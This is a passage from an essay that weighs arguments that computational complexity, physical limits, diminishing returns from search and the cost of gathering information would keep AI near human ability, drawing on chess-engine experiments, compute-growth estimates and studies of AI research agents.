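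But the trick depends on the strange distances. On an ordinary map, a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so a simple method can guarantee a tour at most twice as long as the best. The method finds the shortest network of roads that connects all the towns, then follows every road in both directions, skipping towns already visited. The network can't be longer than the best tour, since removing one leg from that tour would leave a connected network. Whether a problem is hard to approximate can therefore depend on details that an outsider might not notice, and the practical version is often easier.

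Cryptography is the most important exception, because its designers make problems difficult on purpose. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product takes impractically long with the best methods in public use if the primes are large enough. An attacker can't rely on only the worst cases being hard because, as Zhang explains, a cipher needs problems that are hard in the cases it actually generates, and designers choose those cases accordingly. Even so, the difficulty is usually an assumption based on years of failed attacks, and AI can try new ones. Zhang cites two AI-assisted attacks that Anthropic reported in July 2026, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a standard cipher. Neither compromised a system in use.

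In the discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI*, one participant expects some ciphers to withstand even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would limit it much in practice. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a similar point about the US National Security Agency, which has obtained encrypted information without solving the mathematical problem, by stealing keys, tampering with equipment and exploiting faulty software. An AI that can't break a cipher may still find a way around it, although a defender with equally capable AI could block many of these routes.

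### Brains are subject to the same limits

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's reply to premise 3, which is probably the most important one. If P ≠ NP, the limit plausibly applies to brains as much as to computers, so it "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". Aaronson writes that machines could outdo us with imperfect heuristics that are better than our own, without having to solve every NP-hard problem quickly.

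As with chaos, a limit that applies to every agent need not be close to human ability, and premise 3 does not show that it is. If anything, hard problems make good heuristics more valuable, because when nobody can find the best answer by brute force, success depends on how well an agent guesses where to look. We have no particular reason to think that evolution gave people the best possible heuristics for subjects our ancestors never encountered, such as chip design.

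The third step of the reconstruction, that the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems, still holds to some extent when two agents use the same method. If the work doubles with every element and one agent can manage 20 elements, an agent a million times faster will manage 40. It is debatable whether 40 is only slightly more than 20, but if the first agent could manage 1,000, the faster one would manage 1,020, which is certainly only slightly more. The step fails when the agents use different methods. On the same NP-hard problem, the Waterloo team's software can handle tours thousands of times larger than a person with a pencil can.

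### How much processing physics allows

So far we have assumed that an agent might multiply its processing power by a million. Physics limits how much processing power is possible, but the amount actually available will depend on money, chips and electricity.

Physics sets a minimum price for ordinary computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This is the Landauer limit. At room temperature it comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, or about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. Even if every operation has to erase a thousand bits, the chip uses more than 200,000 times the minimum. (In principle, a computer that never erased anything could go below the limit.)

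Physics also limits how fast computers can process information. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann used quantum physics to estimate the maximum rate for any piece of matter. By that estimate, a computer the size of the Earth that had been running for as long as the Earth has existed could have processed about 10^93 bits. This is slightly less than 2^309, so the computer could have gone through all the settings of 308 on–off switches, but not of 309. Bremermann concluded that problems with vast numbers of possibilities call for better methods, because no amount of processing will be enough.

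The brain is also far from these limits, though its processing power is hard to measure. If each of its roughly 86 billion neurons has between 1,000 and 10,000 connections and fires about once a second, the connections carry roughly 10^14 to 10^15 signals a second. If we count each signal as one operation, a single H100 is at least as fast as a brain. But nobody knows whether signals are the right thing to count. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that counting the activity of every receptor as a calculation would give a much higher figure.

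On the lower count, a data centre with 700,000 of these chips, which would draw about a gigawatt, has as much raw processing power as 700,000 to 7 million brains. If it used all that power on a search in which each added element doubles the work, it could handle only 19 to 23 more elements than one brain using the same method. Premise 3 is right about that kind of search. But people rarely solve problems that way, and the figures are weak evidence of what a machine could do with better methods or when working on many tasks at once.

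### The price of computing and the limits on growth

Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" is growing about 10-fold a year. Better hardware has increased computing per dollar about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the past decade, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. The product of these three factors is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold in a decade. An exhaustive search whose work doubles with each added element could then handle about 33 more elements.

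The price of the work AI systems actually do has fallen very quickly. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Hardware improving at 1.5 times a year explains only a small part of that. Most of the rest comes from better algorithms, more efficient ways of running the models, and price competition. An argument based only on running the same method on faster machines therefore omits most of what has made AI cheaper.

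But Epoch AI's figure measures the falling price of a fixed level of performance, not the cost of reaching the next level. Genewein and colleagues say that if each further gain in ability requires exponentially more effective compute, even exponential growth in computing will produce only linear progress. They don't think anyone can yet say definitively whether this pattern will hold.

Spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. Suppose a company's use of electricity grows in line with its spending on chips, 2.5-fold a year, starting from one gigawatt. After nine years it would need about 3,800 gigawatts, more than the whole world now generates on average. Well before that, it would run short of power stations, grid connections or factories able to make the chips. More efficient chips would postpone these limits by only a few years. Heylighen adds that chip components must eventually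 stop shrinking as they approach the size of atoms.

If spending stopped growing, computing would still get cheaper for as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that these improvements would cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Shortages of chips and electricity can therefore slow the growth of AI considerably, but they would not make it stop at the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics allow human intelligence at that power, and a gigawatt is enough for 50 million brains.

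## What more search buys, and how much small advantages matter

A machine with far more computing power may still make only slightly better decisions than a slower one. Chess is a good place to test whether slightly better decisions make a machine only slightly more capable, because researchers can control how much a program searches, then look at both the moves it chooses and the games it wins.

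### How often more search changes a move

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* describes an experiment with Stockfish, one of the world's strongest chess programs. Guinn produced 100 different middle-game positions by having Stockfish play itself 100 times and stopping each game after 20 moves. Stockfish then chose a move in each position after examining a fixed number of possible continuations, which Guinn doubled at each level. The reference set for each position was the best three moves from a search of 2^34 positions (about 17 billion), which took roughly four hours.

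Guinn concludes that search has diminishing returns. At first, larger searches agreed with the reference set much more often than smaller ones, but then the improvement levelled off. A search of 2^23 positions was as likely to pick a best move as a search of 2^30, which is 128 times larger. Beyond about 2^19 positions, each doubling changed the program's choice only about 5 per cent of the time.

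If each doubling changes 5 per cent of the moves, the seven doublings from 2^23 to 2^30 could change about 30 per cent of them, yet agreement with the reference set didn't improve. Most of the changes were probably between moves of nearly equal value, which the three-move reference set would often fail to distinguish. The experiment was also so small that chance could easily hide a gain of three or four percentage points, since each position counts for one point.

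Counting changed moves gives every change the same weight, so replacing one good move with another counts as much as avoiding the loss of a queen. Guinn chose this measure because winning percentages are hard to interpret when the players are very unequal. If one player always beats another, we can't tell whether the winner is twice as good or a million times as good. That is a real difficulty, but players make moves to win, and we can only learn which changes matter by looking at results.

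### From better moves to won games

The Elo system rates chess players by their results. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64.

Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the program's developers, includes a match of 1,000 games in which one copy of Stockfish had eight times as much time as the other. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a lead of about 218 Elo points. If the program examines about a million positions a second, the two copies examined very roughly 2^21 and 2^24 positions per move. Guinn found that a doubling in this range changes 5 per cent of moves, so three doublings would change about one move in seven. The comparison is rough, since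 the two tests may have used different versions of the program. But it suggests how changing a small share of moves can produce a lopsided match, since each side makes dozens of moves in a game and a single serious mistake can lose it.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured how more search affected the moves and scores of a small neural network that learned chess by playing itself. In 72.4 per cent of positions, the network chose the same move with 600 searches as with 10,000. Yet increasing the number of searches per move from 200 to 1,600 raised its average score against a fixed opponent from 0.318 to 0.748.

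Guinn is still right that the returns diminish. In the developers' tests, looking one half-move further ahead gained Stockfish about 190 Elo points at a depth of eight half-moves, but only 52 at eighteen. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points. The figure for Go was 246. Computing power therefore had to grow exponentially for ratings to rise steadily. However, programmers were also improving their methods over those decades, so the historical pattern can't cleanly separate the effect of more computing power from that of better programs.

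### Better judgement in place of deeper search

Guinn's reference moves came from Stockfish, the same program that produced the moves under test. If Stockfish misjudged some kind of position at every depth, the test would count the mistake as correct and mark down a better program for avoiding it.

Stockfish's judgement turned out to have a lot of room for improvement. When Guinn's paper appeared in 2020, the program evaluated positions using rules that people had written. A few months later, Stockfish 12 introduced a small neural network to evaluate them. Its developers reported that, against the previous version, it typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, an article on Chess.com, reports that the program examined only about half as many positions per second with the network as without it. Leela Chess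 Zero, a program built around a larger network, examined about a thousandth as many as the traditional Stockfish and performed comparably in the site's 600-game tournament.

Thompson and colleagues cite an even larger reduction in the computing power needed to play strong chess. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, could examine 200 million positions a second. A later study found that a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level.

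In Braun's results, the main network reached a rating of 2,925 with 1,000 searches per move, while a network about 13 times smaller reached 2,873 with 100,000. Even if each of its searches took 13 times as much computing, the main network needed only about a seventh of the smaller one's total computing to play at least as well.

Guinn anticipated part of this reply, pointing out that neural networks plateau too. After a while, more training or extra layers add little, and extra layers can even make a network worse. But those plateaus apply to particular designs, and Stockfish's developers have kept changing theirs. Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. Stockfish 19, released in 2026 with another new network, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18. Gains like these don't show up in an experiment that varies only the amount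 of search.

### How small advantages add up

*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes the step from slightly better decisions to slight consequences. One of its examples compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The gap is 476 points, so the formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, its chance of winning a best-of-five match is

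1 − (10 × 0.94² × 0.06³ + 5 × 0.94 × 0.06⁴ + 0.06⁵) ≈ 0.998.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* therefore estimates that Carlsen would win about one match in 500. The figure is only illustrative, because an expected score also counts draws. Stockfish's developers warn that ratings from different groups of opponents are hard to compare, and Carlsen's rating comes from games against people, while Komodo's comes from games against other programs.

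Much smaller advantages can also decide a contest if it is long enough. Guinn estimates that a player who finds a better move than the opponent 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games. A player who wins 60 per cent of games has a 68 per cent chance of winning a best-of-five match and about a 98 per cent chance of winning a best-of-101 match.

The effect is stronger when one failure ruins the whole project. An agent that completes each of 100 steps with 99 per cent reliability will finish the project 37 per cent of the time. An agent with 99.9 per cent reliability per step will finish it 90 per cent of the time, even though the difference between the two agents is hard to notice on a single step.

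Gains can also compound. An investor who earns 8 per cent a year instead of 7 will have only about 5 per cent more money after five years, but 59 per cent more after fifty. The effect of compounding therefore depends on how many rounds there are and how quickly they come. A machine that reinvests its gains every week has an advantage over a person who does so every year, even if the gain per round is the same.

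Competition can turn a small lead into most of the reward, as when a runner wins a race by a hundredth of a second. Suppose a delivery company keeps 3 per cent of its revenue as profit. If better planning cuts its costs by 2 per cent, its profit rises by about 65 per cent. It could instead cut its prices by 2 per cent. A rival with the same margin would lose two-thirds of its profit if it had to match the cut.

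Guinn accepts much of this. A machine that predicts the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate trading, and clients will prefer an accountant who finds 3 per cent more in tax savings. Guinn writes that a machine only has to be "just 3% better" than a worker to take that worker's job, not a thousand times smarter. Guinn still doubts that machines will outwit humanity, partly because people could use other machines as tools against them. But that reply depends on people having reliable tools that are nearly as good as the machines they are up against.

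Comparing the quality of single decisions leaves out speed and the number of copies that can run. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that producing a champion Go player takes a pool of millions of children and at least 15 years of training, while anyone with the files can copy Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero to another computer. With enough chips, a machine no better than a good accountant could therefore do the work of the whole profession. But the copies would share the same blind spots, so a million of them would be less useful than a million different experts on problems that call for a variety of approaches.

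The essay also compares animals. A cat has about 760 million neurons, roughly eleven times as many as a mouse, but doesn't seem eleven times as clever. People have about 113 times as many as a cat, and according to the essay, the extra neurons brought diminishing returns at each step. People nevertheless took over the planet. This is only a loose precedent for AI, because elephants have about three times as many neurons as we do, and much of our power comes from language and knowledge from earlier generations.

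### When small gains stay small

A small advantage produces reliable gains only when an agent can repeat the decision many times. Someone whose decisions succeed 51 per cent of the time, instead of 50, would need nearly 7,000 independent decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding more often than failing. An automated trading firm can reach that number quickly, but a government will never face that many decisions about going to war. In rare decisions that depend mostly on luck, a slightly better adviser may never have a visible effect.

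Competition can also remove an advantage. Traders who notice that a share is too cheap buy it, which pushes the price up until the opportunity is gone. If every accountancy firm buys the same software, clients get the extra 3 per cent in tax savings and no firm is ahead of the others. Such competition limits what the owner of an AI can earn from it, but an accountant without the software is still worse off.

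On some tasks, small gains can't add up to much because little improvement is possible. For example, the best known travelling-salesman tour of the world is already almost as short as it can be.

Chess between the best programs has become a similar case. Stockfish's developers say that from balanced openings, nearly all games between top programs of similar strength end in draws. In their example, a program wins a match convincingly with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, but the Elo formula gives it a lead of only about 60 points. In a March 2026 forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass writes that doubling a program's speed used to gain about 70 points and now gains the top programs almost nothing. The likely reason is that good play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a perfect player couldn't beat an opponent that makes no serious mistakes.

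People are nowhere near that ceiling. Stockfish's developers say they can hardly measure the gap between it and human players any more, because a person would have to keep playing until they had at least a handful of wins and draws. Extra intelligence in chess makes a large difference between top programs and people, even though it is nearly worthless in matches between the programs themselves.

### The choice of scale

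Walsh notes that whether intelligence grows exponentially "depends entirely on the scale" we use to measure it. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line. Claims about diminishing returns also depend on the scale.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses chess to show how the rate of progress depends on the scale used to measure it. Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. Ord notes that progress can show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another, and that researchers rarely discuss which scale is more natural.

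Braun's ratings show how much this can matter. The table's last column converts each Elo gain into a change in the odds.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain from ten times more search | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 2.2 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 searches took ten times the work and multiplied the odds by 15, an increasing return. The later steps show diminishing returns on both scales, though they may slightly understate the value of search because Braun ran the largest searches partly in parallel, which makes each one a little less effective. The return in odds is proportional when a tenfold increase in computing adds 400 Elo points, which multiplies the odds by ten. The historical gain of 242 points multiplies them by about four, so even in odds the return on computing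 has been less than proportional.

Elo gaps also depend on how testers set up the games. With longer thinking times, Stockfish 17 led version 14 by 164 points when games began from openings that favour one side, but by only 72 from more balanced ones. Stockfish's developers therefore also measure how much more time the older version needs to match the newer one. Version 14 needed about 6 times as long in fast games and 16 times as long in slower ones, even though the Elo gap from balanced openings fell from 108 to 72 as the games got longer.

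The same problem arises when measuring reliability outside games. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent can look small because it is less than one percentage point, but it makes the average time between failures ten times longer. That average can also exaggerate an improvement. Ord notes that it would become infinite at 100 per cent reliability, even though the system might still be able to do only a narrow range of tasks.

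Thompson and colleagues also found that steady gains needed exponentially more computing in work that people measure in ordinary units, so the scale alone doesn't explain diminishing returns. Ten times more computing improved three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree. At the oil company BP, it raised the share of successful wells by 43 percentage points, although with computing held constant, the share fell by 14 points a year as the easier wells ran out. The value of such gains depends on how people use them, and a third of a degree makes no difference to someone choosing a coat. But an onshore well costs at least $4.9 million to drill, so a company that drills 100 of them saves about that much with each extra percentage point, because one fewer well fails.

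## The cost of collecting information about the world

Better computing helped BP choose where to drill, but the company still had to drill to find out whether it had chosen well. This is an example of Premise 4, that information about the world is dispersed and costly to collect. An agent may reason perfectly and still lack a fact that it can only get by drilling a hole, running an experiment or asking someone who is reluctant to answer. People face the same expense, so the comparison depends on whether machines can get the facts more cheaply than people or manage with fewer of them.

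### How much a test can tell

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 60 per cent of the time, and we initially consider the two equally likely. If it is weighted, how many flips will it take to reach odds of 100 to 1 that it is?

A head is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely from the weighted coin as from the fair one, so each head multiplies the odds by 1.2. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying odds, and natural logarithms measure evidence in units called nats. On average, one flip of the weighted coin yields

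0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201 nats.

Odds of 100 to 1 require ln 100 ≈ 4.605 nats, or about 229 flips on average. (The true figure is slightly higher, because the last flip usually carries the odds a little past the target.)

This assumes that we check the odds after every flip and stop as soon as they are good enough. Someone who fixed the number of flips in advance would need about 530 for similar reliability, so stopping early saves more than half the flips on average. But more thought can't reduce the average much below 229. At five seconds each, those flips take 19 minutes, however fast the agent thinks between them.

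An agent could still save time in other ways. It could flip many coins from the same batch at once, if they all have the same weighting. It could look for flips that someone has already recorded, or find a better test. Suppose the weighted coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time when spun on a table, while the fair one still lands heads half the time. Each spin then yields 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.368 nats, and about 13 spins are enough.

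Intelligence could help the agent here by finding a test about 18 times as informative, even though it can't create evidence. If a spin took 18 times the resources of a flip, the agent would gain nothing. The strength of premise 4 therefore depends on how often better tests and unread records exist, and on how much better machines are than people at finding them.

### A mind that can only change itself

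Benthall's argument about data uses the same mathematics. The agent in the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule,

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D),

where H is a hypothesis, D is the data, and the prior, P(H), is the probability the agent gave the hypothesis before seeing the data. Benthall identifies four ways such an agent could predict better, and asks how far it could get with each by modifying itself.

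| Way to predict better | In the coin example | Limit on improvement |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate calculation | Multiplying the odds correctly | A perfect calculation |
| Faster calculation | Multiplying them sooner | The speed of the hardware |
| A better prior | Better starting odds | The agent has no basis for changing it without data |
| Better data | More flips, or a better test | No fixed limit, but the agent must deal with the outside world |

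Benthall's paper replies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who models the growth of intelligence, I, as dI/dt = O/R, where O is the effort put into improving the system and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If a more intelligent system puts in proportionally more effort and R stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that if R also rises in proportion to intelligence, for instance because the easy improvements come first, growth is only linear. Linear growth would rule out an explosion, but the machine would still pass the human level and keep improving.

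When Benthall posted the paper on an online forum, one reader objected that it showed only that self-improvement must stop somewhere, possibly far above human ability. A perfect calculation is a very distant limit, because no real computer can finish weighing every possible explanation of the data.

Benthall held that an agent can't improve its prior intelligently. In another reply, the reader argued that learning good priors from experience is a large part of becoming capable. An agent that had examined many coins from the same maker might start at odds of 10 to 1 that this one was weighted, and would then need only about 114 flips. Strictly, this doesn't refute Benthall's model, in which the earlier coins would count as data. But an agent's data then include everything it has ever learned, so it may need few new observations for a new problem.

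The same reader thought an AI with access to the internet would have far more data than it could process in any reasonable time. This was a good reply when developers had trained AI systems on little text, but it is weaker now that the training data includes a large share of the text people have put online.

### Finding new things in old data

Heylighen, who made a similar argument in 2012, thinks the supply of recorded human knowledge is nearly exhausted as training material. Language models improved quickly because billions of documents already contained what people had learned over thousands of years of observing, testing and arguing. The models have now absorbed most of it, so Heylighen expects further training on the same material to add less and less. In Heylighen's view, reflection can help an agent correct mistakes and understand more deeply, but can't supply much knowledge of the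 world beyond the data the agent already has.

However, data can contain a lot that nobody has noticed. Heylighen allows for this, and suggests that neural networks might find unknown molecular causes of cancer in existing records. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery of this kind, made without new observations. About 950 agents running its Claude model searched existing DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

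Whether the agents were first is in dispute. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic responded, in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them.

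If Mestre is right about the overlap, people could find the system too, and the case is better evidence of speed than of superior insight. Either way, the databases contained something that almost nobody had noticed. Its function was still unknown in early October. More searching might suggest what the enzymes do, but someone will probably have to make and test them in a laboratory to be sure.

Even collecting existing data can be difficult. Anthropic describes a test in which several AI research agents had to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. The strongest models still made too many mistakes to build a reliable dataset. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent once the researchers gave them a conventional retrieval program, so this difficulty was easy to remove.

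Heylighen also claims that collecting meaningful data takes physical work in the world, guided by intuition, experience and values, and that no independent AI system could do it. Heylighen says people do it best together, with the help of AI, robots, satellites and microscopes. That may be true, but no independent person could do it either. An astronomer without a telescope, for example, would learn very little about distant galaxies. A fair comparison would give people and machines the same instruments, and a machine can already operate many of them through a computer.

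### Choosing better experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments, using eight problems in AI research on subjects such as choosing the data for training a language model. The system under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI programmer, the same one throughout, ran the experiments on a single H100 chip, using up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions and without AI help in planning. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

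Each system's score is the chip time the expert needed to reach a result divided by the chip time the system needed to reach the same result. A system that takes 20 hours to match what took the expert 40 scores 2. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That is like needing about 100 flips of the coin where the best expert needed 229. Each of its attempts cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

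More thinking seems to have replaced some of the experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient. The interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no improvement. But a real gain is plausible because the model began to write down numerical predictions before seeing results, decide in advance what would make it abandon an experiment, and search the literature more widely.

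An agent that could predict an experiment's result perfectly wouldn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the study, given the results of earlier ones. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.608 on their scale. They repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each and estimated that the irreducible error was at least 0.211. The best models' error was about halfway between the two. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap around October 2030, which would let them skip many experiments.

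The tasks suited this kind of skill, because scoring usually took less than ten minutes and gave a clear result. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version in which the models didn't know how their work would be scored. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four problems, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had known the scoring method. But the drop suggests that part of the models' advantage depends on quick, reliable feedback.

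The experts were also better at judging whether a result was due to chance. The strongest first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment, so it risked mistaking chance for a real improvement, like taking a lucky run of heads as evidence that the coin is weighted.

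### Deciding what would count as an answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that came with no score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments on rented chips.

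The papers' human authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had started with hypotheses similar to the human authors' own. But they gave up the most ambitious hypotheses after small tests, some on data they had made up or picked by hand. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats.

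Heylighen cites this study as evidence that AI agents do worse than people on open-ended questions even with plenty of computing. The result supports that claim, but it is poor evidence for premise 4. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so the cost of information didn't stop them. They drew conclusions from too little evidence when they could have collected more. A better model might not make that mistake, although an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

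The two studies are more consistent than their headline results suggest. In *TasteVal*, the same Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, a difference that could easily be chance. So it could choose good experiments when it had a score to track its progress, but chose badly when it had to decide for itself how much evidence was enough. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Even so, the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance when they judged the drafts by the conference's standards.

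Most important discoveries begin with a question that comes with no way to score the answers. If AI remains weak at such questions, premise 4 will hold in practice for some time, because an agent that can't tell which information it needs will spend most of its resources on information it doesn't need.

### Delays that thought does not shorten

An agent with perfect judgement would still have to wait for some answers. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024, lists five things that limit what even a very intelligent system can achieve:

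- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and people react at their own pace
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them
- complexity, including chaos
- human constraints, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force. Hiring more pilots helps little when there are no planes left for them to fly. Experiments also have to run one after another when the result of each determines the design of the next, so ten experiments that each last a month take ten months, however many laboratories are free.

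AI can speed up one part of a project while the rest still takes time, as with the design of protein binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, engineers have typically taken months to design one from scratch. Claude has now designed working binders, but two outside firms had to make and test them, which still takes weeks. If design takes twelve weeks and making and testing take three, faster design could shorten each round from fifteen weeks to three at most, a fivefold gain. Better designs could also save time by reducing the number of rounds.

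Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent discoveries made with AI have been in fields where researchers can check results relatively quickly, such as mathematics. It also describes how Claude Opus 5 turned a laboratory's raw measurements of chemical samples into finished results in about 20 minutes, and these closely matched the laboratory's own analysis. But Claude could start only after someone had made the compounds and measured them.

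Clinical trials are the hardest case. Suppose a trial of a heart drug needs to record 300 heart attacks to show a convincing difference, and 3 per cent of the patients have one each year. The trial takes about four years with 2,500 patients and about one year with 10,000. With 100,000 it would take only five weeks, but a drug that needs a year to work would show no benefit by then. Spending more money to enrol more patients can therefore shorten a trial, but not below the time the treatment takes to work. To learn whether a treatment helps people survive for ten years, researchers have to wait ten years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival.

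An AI could save years by choosing better drugs to test, even if each trial took as long as it does now. A company runs ten trials on average for each success if one candidate in ten succeeds, but only two if half of them do. The AI would need good evidence about which drugs are likely to work, and much of that would come from earlier trials, including failures that companies may not have published.

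Amodei expects intelligent agents to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of progress in biology, and that having far more good researchers could increase the rate of these discoveries tenfold. One piece of evidence is CRISPR, which scientists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to adapt for editing genes. If they lacked an idea, a more intelligent agent might have supplied it much sooner.

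The example only partly supports Amodei, because researchers spent some of those years on experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria. The tenfold figure is also a guess. But it is plausible that some discoveries are delayed because no one has noticed them, even after most of the data have been collected, and the enzyme search may be another example.

*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a response on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but argues that human failings, institutions and laws will slow progress more than he allows. That disagreement is about speed. A regulator who makes everyone wait five years delays a company of people and a company of machines equally, but the drug developed by the machines may be better.

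### Knowledge that only the person on the spot has

Some useful information comes from sources other than experiments. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, described knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle this week. Such knowledge is scattered among millions of people, often contradictory and soon out of date. Officials can't collect it as statistics, because statistics group together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be decisive.

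Hayek was arguing against central economic planning. No central board could gather all this knowledge and issue orders in time, so the "man on the spot" has to make the decisions. He can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know why the price rose.

Hayek's argument doesn't depend on how clever the planners are, so it also applies to a superintelligence in a data centre. The superintelligence would be as ignorant of the idle machine and the half-empty ship as a brilliant official, and for the same reason. But it could read prices as easily as anyone else, and by this argument people have no advantage over machines that are also on the spot. A company could run a copy of an AI in every warehouse, and each copy could watch the local stock and trade with the others.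 Hayek's solution, to leave decisions to those with local knowledge, would then work with machines making many of the decisions.

Sensors and software also weaken the objection to statistics. An official in 1945 had to work with totals and averages, because nobody could read a million separate reports. A computer can store every item's location and condition and update them each minute. But someone still has to pay to install and maintain the sensors, and a sensor records only what its designers thought worth measuring. A shopkeeper may notice that customers seem worried about their jobs long before anyone thinks of collecting data on it.

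Conversations with AI assistants might fill some of that gap. People describe their work, plans and problems to them in detail, and an assistant can ask follow-up questions that no survey anticipated. If one system could pool millions of these conversations, it would have a great deal of information that no individual or government has. Privacy is an obstacle to this. In the dispute over the enzyme, the Copenhagen scientists had shared unpublished work with Claude, but Anthropic says its own biologists had no access to it. Much of what people tell an AI stays private as long as companies keep their privacy promises, and people would probably share less if they stopped trusting those promises.

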